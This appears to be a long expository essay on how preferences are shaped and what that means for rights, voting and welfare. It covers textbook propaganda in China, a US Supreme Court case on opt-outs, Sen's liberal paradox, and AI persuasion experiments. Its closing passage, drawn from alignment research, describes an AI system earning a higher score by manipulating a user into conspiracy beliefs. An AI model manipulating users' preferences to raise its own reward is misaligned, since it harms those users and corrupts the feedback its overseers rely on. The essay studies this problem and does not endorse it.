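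Students who started high school just before the reform reached their province used the old textbooks for all three years, and students one year behind them used the new ones. The researchers compared the views of these two groups. Younger students might have had different views anyway, so the researchers subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces where both had used the same books. If trust in officials rose by five points between year groups in a province that changed its books and by one point in the other provinces, they would attribute four points to the books. When asked which textbook they had used, nearly 95 per cent of the students picked the cover that the researchers expected.

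Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more and thought bribery less common. They saw China as more democratic, but were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and of free markets. The government had intended all of these changes, which were modest, at around 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 15 per cent of a standard deviation would move a student from the middle of the students who had used the old books to above about 56 per cent of them.

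The reform was less successful in other aims. The new books had no clear effect on students' sense of national identity, their political activity or how often they worked with members of ethnic minorities. Students became slightly less willing to put the environment first, the opposite of what the government wanted, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater distrust of markets.

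Much of the change was in students' beliefs. Two students who disagree about how common bribery is in China may both want honest officials. The questions about the environment, such as whether students would give up income or accept slower growth to protect it, came closer to measuring what they wanted, and the government failed to change those answers. The study is therefore good evidence that a state can change political views through schools, but weaker evidence that it can change preferences in the strict sense.

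Cantoni and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that students were just repeating what they had learned for their exams. No exam had asked students how much they trusted officials, and their answers covered the whole scale from 1 to 5. The new books also did not affect trust in banks, charities, foreign investors or people in general, as they might have if students had become more agreeable.

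Only 18.6 per cent of the invited students took the survey. The rate was about the same for users of the old and new books, which makes it less likely that the low response produced the result. The researchers also went to the dormitories and persuaded 347 of 446 students who had not answered online to fill in a paper version. The effects were in the same direction as in the online survey in 8 of 12 categories, including trust in officials, but the results for political behaviour were quite different. All the students attended one of China's most selective universities, so the books may have affected other young people more or less than they did this group.

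The students had grounds for resisting, since they knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for choosing what they read. Such attempts can backfire, and Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that policies meant to assimilate German-Americans did so in the early twentieth century. In China the new textbooks worked at least in part, but the survey had no question about whether students minded. Even a lack of protest would prove little, since the textbooks may have changed the minds of students who would have objected.

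### Parents and storybooks in Maryland

American parents have more ways to object, and some have gone to court. In the US Supreme Court case *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents of several faiths challenged the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, over five storybooks about sexuality and gender. The school board had approved the books for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. At first it told parents when teachers would use them and let parents withdraw their children from those lessons. Less than a year later the board ended both practices, saying that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes, and the parents sued.

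Two lower courts refused to make the schools excuse the children while the case went on, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a government burdens parents' religious exercise if it makes their children attend lessons that pose "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents want to instil. The phrase comes from *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which Amish parents objected to compulsory high school.

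The school board argued that the books merely exposed children to ideas and taught mutual respect. The majority thought the books went further, by presenting same-sex weddings as occasions for celebration and suggesting that it was hurtful to tie gender to biological sex. The majority also said the board had encouraged teachers to reinforce this message and reprimand children who disagreed. It thought young children were likely to accept a teacher's moral messages without question.

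Nobody had shown that the books had changed any child's mind. The appeals court had called the evidence "threadbare" because it did not show how teachers were using the books in class. The Supreme Court replied that parents need not wait for the harm to happen before they sue, and that courts could consider what would happen if teachers followed the board's instructions. The parents could therefore win without proving that the books would change their children's minds.

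The Court also rejected the suggestion that unhappy parents could send their children to private school or teach them their values at home in the evenings. Many families cannot afford private school, and Maryland can fine or imprison parents whose children unlawfully miss school. In the cultural transmission model, the parents could still try to raise d at home, but without the money for private school, they could not choose who else influenced their children.

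A policy that burdens religious upbringing in this way must serve "interests of the highest order" and be narrowly tailored to them. The majority accepted that schools need to avoid disruption, but noted that the board excused children from lessons in other circumstances. Howe (2025), in *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons*, reports that Justice Clarence Thomas went further in a separate opinion, saying the board had caused the disruption itself by including the books in everyday lessons instead of teaching them in separate units.

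The ruling sent the case back to the lower courts and ordered the schools to notify the parents and excuse their children until the appeals were over. It also affects other school districts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (September 2025), courts should apply the stricter test whenever a government action substantially interferes with a child's religious development or poses the kind of threat described in *Yoder*.

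Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, denies that the decision gives anyone broad permission to remove gay and transgender people from the curriculum. The order supports her reading, because it lets the parents withdraw their own children and leaves the books in the classroom for everyone else. It also reduces the conflict between families, since parents who like the books and parents who dislike them can both get what they want if they care only about their own children. Excusing a few children will not satisfy parents who want every child in the county to hear the lesson, or none to.

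The parents in this lawsuit objected to lessons that might change what their children valued. They did not challenge the school's decisions about where children spend their days, when they eat lunch or which tests they take. They may have minded influence over preferences more than control over outcomes, but the case allows only a rough comparison between the two.

But the law would produce much the same pattern even if they did not. The US Constitution protects religious exercise, so parents can sue over a storybook that contradicts their faith, while a complaint about the lunch hour would fail. The parents who most resent school control may also have already left for private school or home teaching. And parents may accept the lunch hour simply because less is at stake.

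The Court's earlier cases do not neatly separate preferences from outcomes either. Before *Yoder*, it ruled that schools could not make Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag, which they considered a graven image. The salute requirement controlled what the children did, whatever they went on believing. In *Yoder*, the state controlled where Amish teenagers spent their days, and the parents objected largely because of what the teenagers might come to believe there. Parents can thus fight over an outcome because they fear its effect on preferences. None of these studies separates the two. To do so, a researcher would have to change what a child does without changing what the child will later want, and then do the reverse, with equally high stakes for the parents each time.

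Children are also unusual targets of influence. A five-year-old has few settled preferences by which to judge a proposed change, so most of the resistance comes from parents. An adult assistant like Cal could object personally, and we cannot infer from studies of parents how often or how strongly adults would do so.

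## Can each person have the final say over their own life when others care about it?

Many people would give each adult the final say over everything in her personal sphere. Sen proved that such guarantees can conflict with the Pareto principle, because people also have preferences about what others do in private. The conflict can arise even when people's choices don't get in each other's way, as when two people each choose the colour of their own bedroom walls.

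### Lewd and Prude

Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a D. H. Lawrence novel that was notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or no one does. Prude would most like no one to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like to see Prude read it. In Econlib's version, Lewd's second choice is to read it himself, because he might find new ideas for his love life.

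| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book. "Prude reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what Prude does, so Prude's preference decides how they rank, and "no one reads" must rank above "Prude reads". In the same way, Lewd's preference decides between "Lewd reads" and "no one reads", so "Lewd reads" must rank above "no one reads". Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so under the Pareto principle "Prude reads" must rank above "Lewd reads".

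The result is a cycle. "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads", which ranks above "no one reads", which ranks above "Prude reads". If Lewd reads the book, both men would rather Prude did. If Prude reads it, that overrides his wish not to, and if no one reads it, that overrides Lewd's wish to read.

Sen's theorem is more general than the example. It places four conditions on any rule for ranking states on a group's behalf:

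- It must work for every possible combination of rankings.
- It must obey the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of states, whichever way they rank that pair.
- It must not produce cycles.

No rule can meet all four conditions. Suppose one person is decisive over x and y, and another over z and w. If the two pairs are the same, the rule fails when the two people rank those states in opposite ways. If all four states are different, suppose the first person ranks them w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second person's puts z above w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x, so the Pareto principle puts y above z and w above x. Together these rankings form a cycle, with x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. Anyone else in the group can have either person's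 ranking without changing the result. If the two pairs share one state, as they do in Sen's example, the same argument works with that state counted once.

Each man's own ranking is consistent, but the group's is not. Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, trace the cycle to information that the rule leaves out. Because Prude is decisive over whether he reads, the rule doesn't use Lewd's ranking of "Prude reads" against "no one reads". It uses only Lewd's preferences for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads" and for "Lewd reads" over "no one reads". A man who had these two preferences but also preferred "no one reads" to "Prude reads" would have cyclic preferences, yet he would supply the same information. The same is true of Prude. The rule therefore gives the same result for these two consistent men as for two men who both have the cycle as their preferences,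 for whom the Pareto principle alone would produce the cycle.

How often such conflicts arise depends on what people want. Without ties, two people can rank three states in 36 combinations, and only two of those produce a cycle with the rights that Prude and Lewd have. If all 36 were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be about 6 per cent. But Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, calculated that, with few restrictions on people's rankings, the chance approaches certainty as states differ in more features that are nobody's private business.

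In practice, neither preferences nor rights are random. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that members of a community agree to put in a constitution. If the drafters choose well which actions to protect, conflicts with the Pareto principle will be unlikely and will do people little harm when they occur. That seems right for bedroom walls, since few people would give up choosing their own in order to choose a neighbour's. It is less reassuring for religion or sex, where many people care a great deal about what others do.

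### Rights that clash with each other

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that people's rights can clash even without the Pareto principle. *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (Suzumura 2007) reprints a version of his example that Suzumura, Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik published in 1992. Two men each own a white shirt and a blue one. One, a conformist, wants their shirts to match, and the other, a nonconformist, wants them to differ. Gibbard assumed that each man is decisive over every pair of states that differ only in his own choice.

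Suppose both men are wearing white. The nonconformist would rather wear blue, and he has a right to choose, so that outcome ranks above the first. The conformist would then rather wear blue too, so by his right "both in blue" ranks higher still. The nonconformist would now prefer white, and once he is in white, so would the conformist, which brings them back to where they started. Whatever the two men wear, one of them would prefer to change and has a right to.

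Sen's theorem requires only one protected pair for each person, which is not enough to cause this problem. If the conformist had the final say over their own color only when the nonconformist wore white, and the nonconformist only when the conformist wore white, the chain would stop with the conformist in white and the nonconformist in blue. But such limited rights are strange because, as Suzumura points out, it makes little sense to let Ian paint his bedroom pink when everyone else's is yellow but stop him when everyone else's is blue.

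Michael Farrell and Gibbard identified exactly when such clashes can occur. Suppose a line joins two states whenever someone is decisive over them. If the lines form a loop that uses the rights of more than one person, some combination of preferences will make those rights clash. If there is no such loop, the rights are compatible whatever people want. Gibbard's broad rights create a loop as soon as two people have two options each.

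### Meddlesome preferences

The two men's rights no longer clash if each ranks his own shirts the same way whatever the other is wearing. Suppose the conformist always prefers white and the nonconformist always prefers blue. Each man would then use his right only to change into the shirt he prefers. A cycle would require one of them to change back to the shirt he likes less, which neither would use his right to do. The same argument applies to any number of people and options. Dougherty and Edward call such preferences unconditional, and confirm that they rule out cycles as long as the Pareto principle is not also imposed.

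They don't remove Sen's conflict, though. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book, so both can read it. The numbers below are utilities.

| State | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reads | 3 | 0 |
| Only Prude reads | 2 | 2 |
| Only Lewd reads | 1 | 1 |
| Both read | 0 | 3 |

Prude prefers not to read the book whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read it whatever Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads it and each man gets a payoff of 1. Each would get 2 if only Prude read it, because Prude would put up with reading the book to stop Lewd from reading it, and Lewd would go without it to make Prude read it.

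Julian Blau (1975) called preferences like these meddlesome. A person is meddlesome if he disagrees with someone else's choice about their own affairs and feels more strongly about it than about his own choice. Blau inferred strength of feeling from the order in which a person ranks the states. In the version with one copy, Prude ranks "no one reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last. Lewd's choice can move Prude from his best state to his worst, while Prude's own choice can move him only from best to middle. Lewd is meddlesome too, since Prude's choice makes the difference between Lewd's best and worst states.

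If only two people have rights, and each has one protected pair, then Sen's cycle can arise only if both are meddlesome. The cycle must use both rights, because if only one person's right were used, every step would agree with that person's ranking, which has no cycles. So one person must use their right to put x above y, the other must use theirs to put z above w, and both must agree that y is at least as good as z and w at least as good as x. The first person's ranking, from best to worst, is then w, x, y, z. He objects to the second person's choice of z over w, and his own pair lies between those two states. The second person's ranking is y, z, w, x, so she objects in the same way to the first person's choice of x over y.

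The conflict therefore disappears if either man stops meddling. Suppose Prude hated reading the book himself even more than he hated Lewd reading it. The two men would no longer agree that Prude should read it rather than Lewd, and Lewd would read it, though Prude could still wish he wouldn't. Two people can care about what the other does and still avoid both kinds of clash, as long as their preferences are unconditional and their feelings about each other's choices are weak.

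With three or more people who have rights, Blau's condition is no longer enough, because several milder objections can combine to complete a cycle. Saari and Petron offer a condition that works for any number of people. A choice imposes what they call a "strong negative externality" on someone if she prefers the rejected state to the chosen one and ranks at least one other state between them. They prove that everyone suffers at least one such externality in every cycle that rights and the Pareto principle produce. If people lost the final say whenever their choice would have this effect on somebody, there would be no cycles. Saari and Petron liken this to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only if someone complains.

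Under this rule, Prude and Lewd would both lose the final say over their own reading, because each objects strongly to the other's choice. A right that lapses when others object strongly enough is of little use to someone whose habits most of her neighbours detest. Whether an objection counts as strong also depends on which options are available. If a neighbour prefers silence to loud music and those are the only two options, her objection to loud music counts as weak. It counts as strong if quiet music is added and she ranks it between them.

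### Limits on the options and permitted moves

Other critics thought Sen had misdescribed rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that exercising a right fixes some feature of the world, such as whether a person lives in Massachusetts or New York, instead of ranking states. The group can then choose only among the states that remain. If Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, only one state remains, so no cycle can arise.

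But both men would still rather Prude read the book. Nozick avoids the contradiction by applying the Pareto principle only to what people's rights leave open. This position is consistent, and natural for someone who thinks rights matter more than satisfying preferences. Someone who cares about the Pareto principle will still ask why the two men should have to accept one outcome when both prefer another.

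Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, also argued that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty. He and several others describe rights with a game form, which specifies the players, the moves each may make and the state that results from each combination of moves, but not the players' preferences. For example, Ann may accept or decline Ben's invitation to a party, but she may not force him at gunpoint to invite her. Her rights are the moves the rules allow her and the moves they forbid others to make against her.

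Suzumura and his co-authors used the two shirts to argue that this fits ordinary ideas better than Sen's account does. Suppose neither man knows what the other wants or will wear, so each avoids his own worst result. The conformist's worst result is to wear white while the other man wears blue, so he wears blue. The nonconformist's worst result is for both to wear blue, so he wears white. The conformist now wishes he had worn white too. If he is decisive over that pair of states, Sen's account implies that his right has gone unmet, although nobody stopped him from wearing white.

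Being decisive over his own shirt can also give the conformist too much power. If he were decisive whatever the nonconformist wore, his right would guarantee that their shirts matched. A right to choose his own shirt should let him avoid wearing blue, but not let him avoid differing from someone who wants to differ from him.

Game forms can also represent rights that don't depend on what their holder wants. A man who longs for martyrdom still has a right that the state not execute him for his religion. A rule that followed his preference would wrongly allow the execution.

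Sen's account does better with other rights. Many people think a Hindu has a right to a cremation with Hindu rites, but he cannot act once he is dead. Suzumura and his co-authors reply that someone else can act for him and choose as he would have chosen. That is sensible, but it makes the right depend on his preferences again, since his representative has to know what he wanted.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) accepted part of the criticism. He distinguished the "process aspect" of liberty, which is being in charge of one's own choices, from the "opportunity aspect", which is being able to get what one would choose in one's private life. He agreed that his original account covered only opportunity, but thought that considering only process was just as narrow.

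A game form does not save the Pareto principle either. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book and are free to decide whether to read it, Prude leaves his unopened, Lewd reads his, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suzumura and his co-authors believe that Sen's conflict persists under virtually every plausible concept of rights. They set out to describe rights correctly, which resolves the shirt example, and did not claim to have solved the book example.

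According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle even when they take into account that people describe the same events differently. For example, Prude may see obscenity where Lewd sees literature.

If no description of rights removes the conflict, either rights or the Pareto principle must sometimes give way. Sen thinks that each should limit the other, and that people's own views about how to balance them should count. Someone might, for example, ask the group to ignore his meddlesome preferences. Sen also complained that the game-form view was inflexible because it did not allow trade-offs between violations of rights. Sugden's article *Rights* (1993) defends ruling out these trade-offs. If rights matter because they are terms on which people could agree to live together, there are good reasons not to trade them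 off.

Sen doubts that comparing how much each person gains or loses would help much, because Lewd's claim to decide what he reads does not rest on his caring more about it than Prude does. But Suzumura showed that such comparisons can at least remove the contradiction, if people may exercise their rights only in ways compatible with giving priority to whoever is worst off. Lewd's right to read could then depend on how miserable Prude is, which seems to leave out the reason Lewd's reading was his own business.

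### Contracts to waive rights

If Prude and Lewd each have a copy, they could also settle the matter themselves by signing a contract under which Prude reads and Lewd doesn't. Each would then get 2 instead of 1. A right to decide what one reads normally includes a right to make promises about it, so a contract that the two men want seems to both respect their rights and satisfy the Pareto principle.

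Gibbard proposed a rule that gives much the same result without a contract. It treats a person as waiving his right if exercising it would lead others to respond in ways that left him no better off. If there is only one copy of the book, Prude could insist on his right not to read it. But Lewd would then insist on reading it, the outcome Prude likes least. So Prude waives his right and reads the book, which both men prefer to Lewd's reading it.

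Jerry Kelly suggested changing this solution slightly so that a person keeps his right if exercising it would leave him just as well off in the end, since he would have nothing to lose. Suzumura proved that this change makes the rule impossible again. He also considered the case where each person can fully predict how the other will respond. This can lead two people out of a prisoner's dilemma like Prude and Lewd's, but it doesn't help when one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

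Sen's main objection to contracts was about enforcement. Once Lewd has promised not to read, Prude can raise his utility from 2 to 3 by leaving his own copy unopened. Lewd can gain just as much by reading in secret while Prude keeps his word. To enforce the contract, a police officer would have to watch Prude to make sure he was really reading and not just turning the pages, and perhaps search Lewd's bedroom for a hidden copy. Sen thought such enforcement would itself seriously threaten liberty. He also doubted that the two men would necessarily sign, since Lewd may want Prude to read the book without wanting to bind him to it.

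The objection is strong for private acts and weaker for public ones. If two neighbours agree to paint the fronts of their houses the same colour, anyone can check from the street whether they did.

People who deal with each other repeatedly may not need the police. Saari and Petron suggest tit-for-tat, in which each person cooperates if the other did so last time. Suppose Prude and Lewd face the same choice with a new book every month. If Prude cheats from now on, he gets 3 this month and 1 in every later month, instead of 2 each time. He gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later month, so he can't expect to profit if there is always at least a 50 per cent chance of another month. However, tit-for-tat works only if each man can find out whether the other has cheated, and private reading is hard to observe.

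### If the question is who comes to like the book

Sen's example is about what people do. To see how the problem changes when it is about what they want, we can replace "reads the book" with "comes to like the book". Prude would most like neither man to acquire this taste, but would rather acquire it himself than have Lewd acquire it. Lewd would most like Prude to acquire it, would next most like to acquire it himself, and would be sorry if neither did. Each man has the final say over his own tastes.

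The cycle is the same as before, because the proof uses only how people rank the states. Prude's right puts "neither likes it" above "Prude likes it", both men prefer "Prude likes it" to "Lewd likes it", and Lewd's right puts "Lewd likes it" above "neither likes it".

This case is new because one of the states would change Prude's ranking, and his right is that the group follows that ranking. Suppose Lewd somehow gets Prude to like the book, and Prude is now glad that he does. From best to worst, his new ranking is "Prude likes it", "neither likes it", "Lewd likes it". The group must follow him in putting "Prude likes it" above "neither likes it", so the cycle disappears. Lewd gets the state he likes best, and judged by Prude's new ranking, Lewd hasn't violated Prude's right.

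That would be less likely if Lewd had merely made him read the book. A man who has read a novel under protest usually goes on wishing that he hadn't, so his ranking still counts against whoever made him do it. (Some readers do come to like what they read, and then the two cases merge.)

One could define Prude's right by the ranking he had before Lewd influenced him. That would protect him from Lewd, but it would have odd results if Prude picked up the book by chance in a library and came to love it. His right would still follow his old ranking and so conflict with his new taste, even though nobody had interfered with him.

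A game form avoids this difficulty because it doesn't refer to anyone's ranking. But liking a book is not a move Prude can make, the way putting on a white shirt is. He can only decide whether to open it or whom to discuss it with. So a right over his own tastes would consist largely of limits on other people. Lewd might be free to lend him the book and praise it, for example, but not to slip him a drug that made him enjoy it. Somebody would have to decide which kinds of influence to allow, and Suzumura and his co-authors deliberately leave aside how a society chooses which moves to permit.

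Contracts would be even harder to enforce. Prude can promise to read a book but can't sensibly promise to like it, and a police officer who watched him read every page still wouldn't know whether he liked it.

Influence over preferences might also solve the original problem. Sen suggested in 1970 that individual liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for group decisions than on people developing values that respect each other's personal choices. In his 1996 reply to critics, also called *Rights*, he again connected the paradox with how people form their preferences when their lives affect one another. If a teacher taught Prude to object less to Lewd reading the book than to reading it himself, the cycle would disappear. But Prude has no reason to welcome the lesson, since Lewd would then read the book, the outcome Prude now likes least.

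## What can a vote or a welfare measure show once preferences have been shaped?

A teacher who softened Prude's objections would remove Sen's cycle without changing the rule that combines his preferences with Lewd's. A party to a conflict can likewise win a vote by changing what voters want, even if nobody cheats and everyone votes sincerely.

### Rules that start from given preferences

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow described voting and the market as ways of "amalgamating the tastes of many individuals". His impossibility theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits with setting the agenda for modern social choice theory, shares two conditions with Sen's. The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings, and it must obey the Pareto principle. With three or more options, no such rule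 can also meet all three of these conditions:

- It always returns a complete and transitive ranking.
- It ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two.
- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

All five conditions concern what a rule does with people's rankings, not how people formed them, so a preference that someone developed over a lifetime counts the same as one she got from a campaign last week.

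Suppose three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, which makes majority voting cycle. Someone who wants A to win then persuades the third person to prefer A to C, changing CAB to ACB. A now beats both B and C by two votes to one. The persuader gets the result they wanted, and the vote looks healthier than before because it no longer cycles.

A more successful persuader might get all three people to rank A first. The Pareto principle would then require the group to rank A first too. Their unanimity would mainly show how good the persuader was, so it would be a weaker reason to accept the result than unanimity usually is.

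Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that researchers who want AI systems to follow society's values have mostly treated those values as fixed. He uses "manipulation" for any action that alters society's combined values in a way that suits whoever takes it. Social choice theorists usually use the word much more narrowly, to mean voting against one's real preferences. Baum's examples include giving a say only to allies, forcibly assimilating rivals and killing them. He also counts teaching ethics, because it changes what students value, though he thinks such teaching is good.

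Somebody must therefore decide which manipulations are acceptable. Baum argues that the standard can't come from society's combined values, because manipulation changes those values. A party that had won over most voters through manipulation could also win a fair referendum on whether its methods were fair.

### The price of a majority

Changing voters' preferences takes money and effort, which limits how often anyone does it. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) modelled what a governing elite would do as AI made persuasion cheaper. In each period the elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change with circumstances. It benefits if its preferred policy goes through, but it needs the support of at least half the public. It can move public support up or down, but moving it twice as far costs more than twice as much.

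Suppose H is 1 and moving support by x costs kx². In the last period, the elite will pay up to 1 to get its way, so it will move support by at most 1/√k, the x at which kx² = 1.

| k | Furthest the elite will move support | Lowest support from which it will act | Cost of raising support from 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 6.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | about 0.06 |

The elite stops raising support at 0.5 because going further would cost more and gain it nothing. When k falls from 25 to 6.25, the same amount of persuasion costs a quarter as much, so the elite can shift support twice as far for the same cost. It can then pass a policy that 85 per cent of people initially oppose, at a cost of 6.25 × 0.35², or about 0.77.

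An elite that expects to govern for longer also has to allow for the chance that it will change its mind. Suppose k is 25 and 60 per cent of people support policy 1. The elite wants policy 1 today but has an even chance of wanting policy 0 tomorrow, and it cares about both days equally. It already has a majority for policy 1, but if it leaves opinion alone and then wants policy 0, getting it will cost 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is 0.125 on average. Its best plan is to lower support for policy 1 to about 57 per cent today, which is still enough for policy 1 to pass. This costs about 0.03 and cuts tomorrow's average cost to about 0.06.

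Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, however far ahead it plans. When persuasion costs less, the elite approaches the split faster. Kunievsky calls this polarisation, but only in the sense of how evenly people divide. A public split 50–50 over a question nobody cares much about counts as fully polarised, so the result doesn't imply that the two halves will hate each other.

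The calculation changes if two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. Suppose support for policy 1 is again 60 per cent, the first elite wants policy 1 today, and its rival governs tomorrow. If k is 25, the rival will find it worthwhile to move opinion by anything less than 20 points, so it will get its way tomorrow if the first elite does nothing. The first elite does better by raising support to 70 per cent, where the rival would gain nothing by overturning the majority. This costs 0.25 and is worth 0.5 to the first elite on average, since it has an even chance of still wanting policy 1 tomorrow.

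Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". Cheaper persuasion can make it not worth reaching. If k is 6.25, the first elite would have to raise support to 90 per cent to stop its rival, which would cost 0.56 for an average gain of 0.5, so it leaves support at 60 per cent. If support had started at 80 per cent, the move to 90 would have cost only 0.06 and been worthwhile. If k fell below 4, the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations of long contests, opinion moves to an even split when persuasion is cheap, because neither elite can stop the other.

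The size of a majority can be misleading when an elite has shaped voters' preferences. An elite that is preparing to abandon a policy may have produced 57 per cent support for it, while one that fears its successor may have produced 70 per cent.

All this is theoretical, and Kunievsky assumes that opinion stays where the last elite left it and that only the elite in power can move it. The model also doesn't specify whether the elite changes what people want, gives them information or rewards them for their support, or whether the elite's aims are selfish or public-spirited.

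### How far AI systems have moved opinion

Experiments offer some evidence on how much AI systems can persuade people and how long the effects last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

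The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

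The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' replies. When the researchers limited the systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

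In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers asked about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave the charity group a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and found no detectable effect of the earlier persuasion on how much people gave.

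Such decay would make a semi-lock much weaker. Suppose an elite paid to raise support from 60 to 70 per cent, and the gain shrank by the same proportion as in the experiments before its rival took office. Support would be back to about 61 per cent, and overturning the policy would cost the rival a third of what it would gain by doing so. The comparison is loose, because the experiments measured average agreement and the model uses the share of people who agree. A real campaign could also repeat its conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether that would make the effects last.

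It is also unclear how much the AI systems changed what people wanted. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the systems to persuade by providing information, so participants may mostly have changed their minds about what the policies would do. To find out, the researchers would have had to correct the false claims and see whether people returned to their old views.

A vote doesn't distinguish between these cases, however, and in either case its outcome may depend on who has access to the best persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could go to rich campaigns and states, or to the companies that build AI models, which can decide what those models argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with better-funded rivals.

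### Wanting less

Influence can distort measures of welfare as well as votes. Economists often measure welfare by how far people get what they want, so people can score higher by getting more or by wanting less. Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them, or 40 per cent. If she gets four more, she has 80 per cent of what she wants. If she instead stops wanting five of the things she lacks, she has four of the five things she still wants, which is also 80 per cent.

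Philosophers call preferences that have shrunk to fit someone's circumstances adaptive preferences. In 1983 the political theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, and Elster thought this was a reason to doubt that standard. He also distinguished the fox, who doesn't choose his change of taste, from someone who deliberately learns to want only what she can have.

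Sen was concerned with people whom poverty had taught to expect little. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen didn't conclude that the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described an Indian woman who carried bricks for less pay than men received, with no prospect of promotion, and did not protest because she thought that was how things were. Sen and Nussbaum would rather judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health or take part in politics.

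Such a change can happen without anyone intending it. The brickyard's owner may have wanted only cheap labour. But an employer who controls what workers get may end up influencing what they want without trying to persuade them, and their contentment can then look like support for the wages.

Anyone allowed to set aside a woman's stated preferences as "adaptive" gains power over her and may be wrong about her. The philosopher Uma Narayan discussed Muslim women in Delhi who found veiling uncomfortable but valued the standing it gave them in their community. They knew they were making the best of limited options. One way to test whether such women have stopped wanting what they can't have is to offer them something better. A woman who accepts probably never stopped wanting it, but one who refuses may either have adapted or disagree with the person making the offer.

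We don't accept every stated preference in other parts of life either. Kanwal and Tran note that health campaigns try to change what smokers want, and that medical ethics distinguishes a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. These practices are easier to defend with evidence of addiction or coercion than when the only evidence is that someone wants less than we think she should.

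### Approval after the change

Someone who has changed another person's preferences may point out that the person is now glad of it. The strength of this defence depends on how likely the person was to be glad whatever the change. If most people whose parents made them learn the piano were later glad, but most whose friends pushed them into smoking were not, their views would be evidence about learning the piano and smoking. But if a drug made people glad of whatever it led them to want, their approval would show only that the drug worked.

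Sometimes a person's earlier and later preferences both seem to deserve weight. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would make him lose his love for his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and want only things like television and mindless work. He would get more of what he wanted than he does now, so if all that matters is how satisfied he is over his life, he should take the pill. Others think we have reason to satisfy the preferences people already have, but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. On that view, his later contentment would not make up for what he loses.

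Engineers face a similar choice in deciding how to score an AI system that can influence its users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would rate each theory −100 now and +100 once converted. Suppose the system would score zero if it left him alone, but it shows him three theories and the first converts him.

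| Whose ratings count | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's before the system influences him | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's as he sees each theory | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

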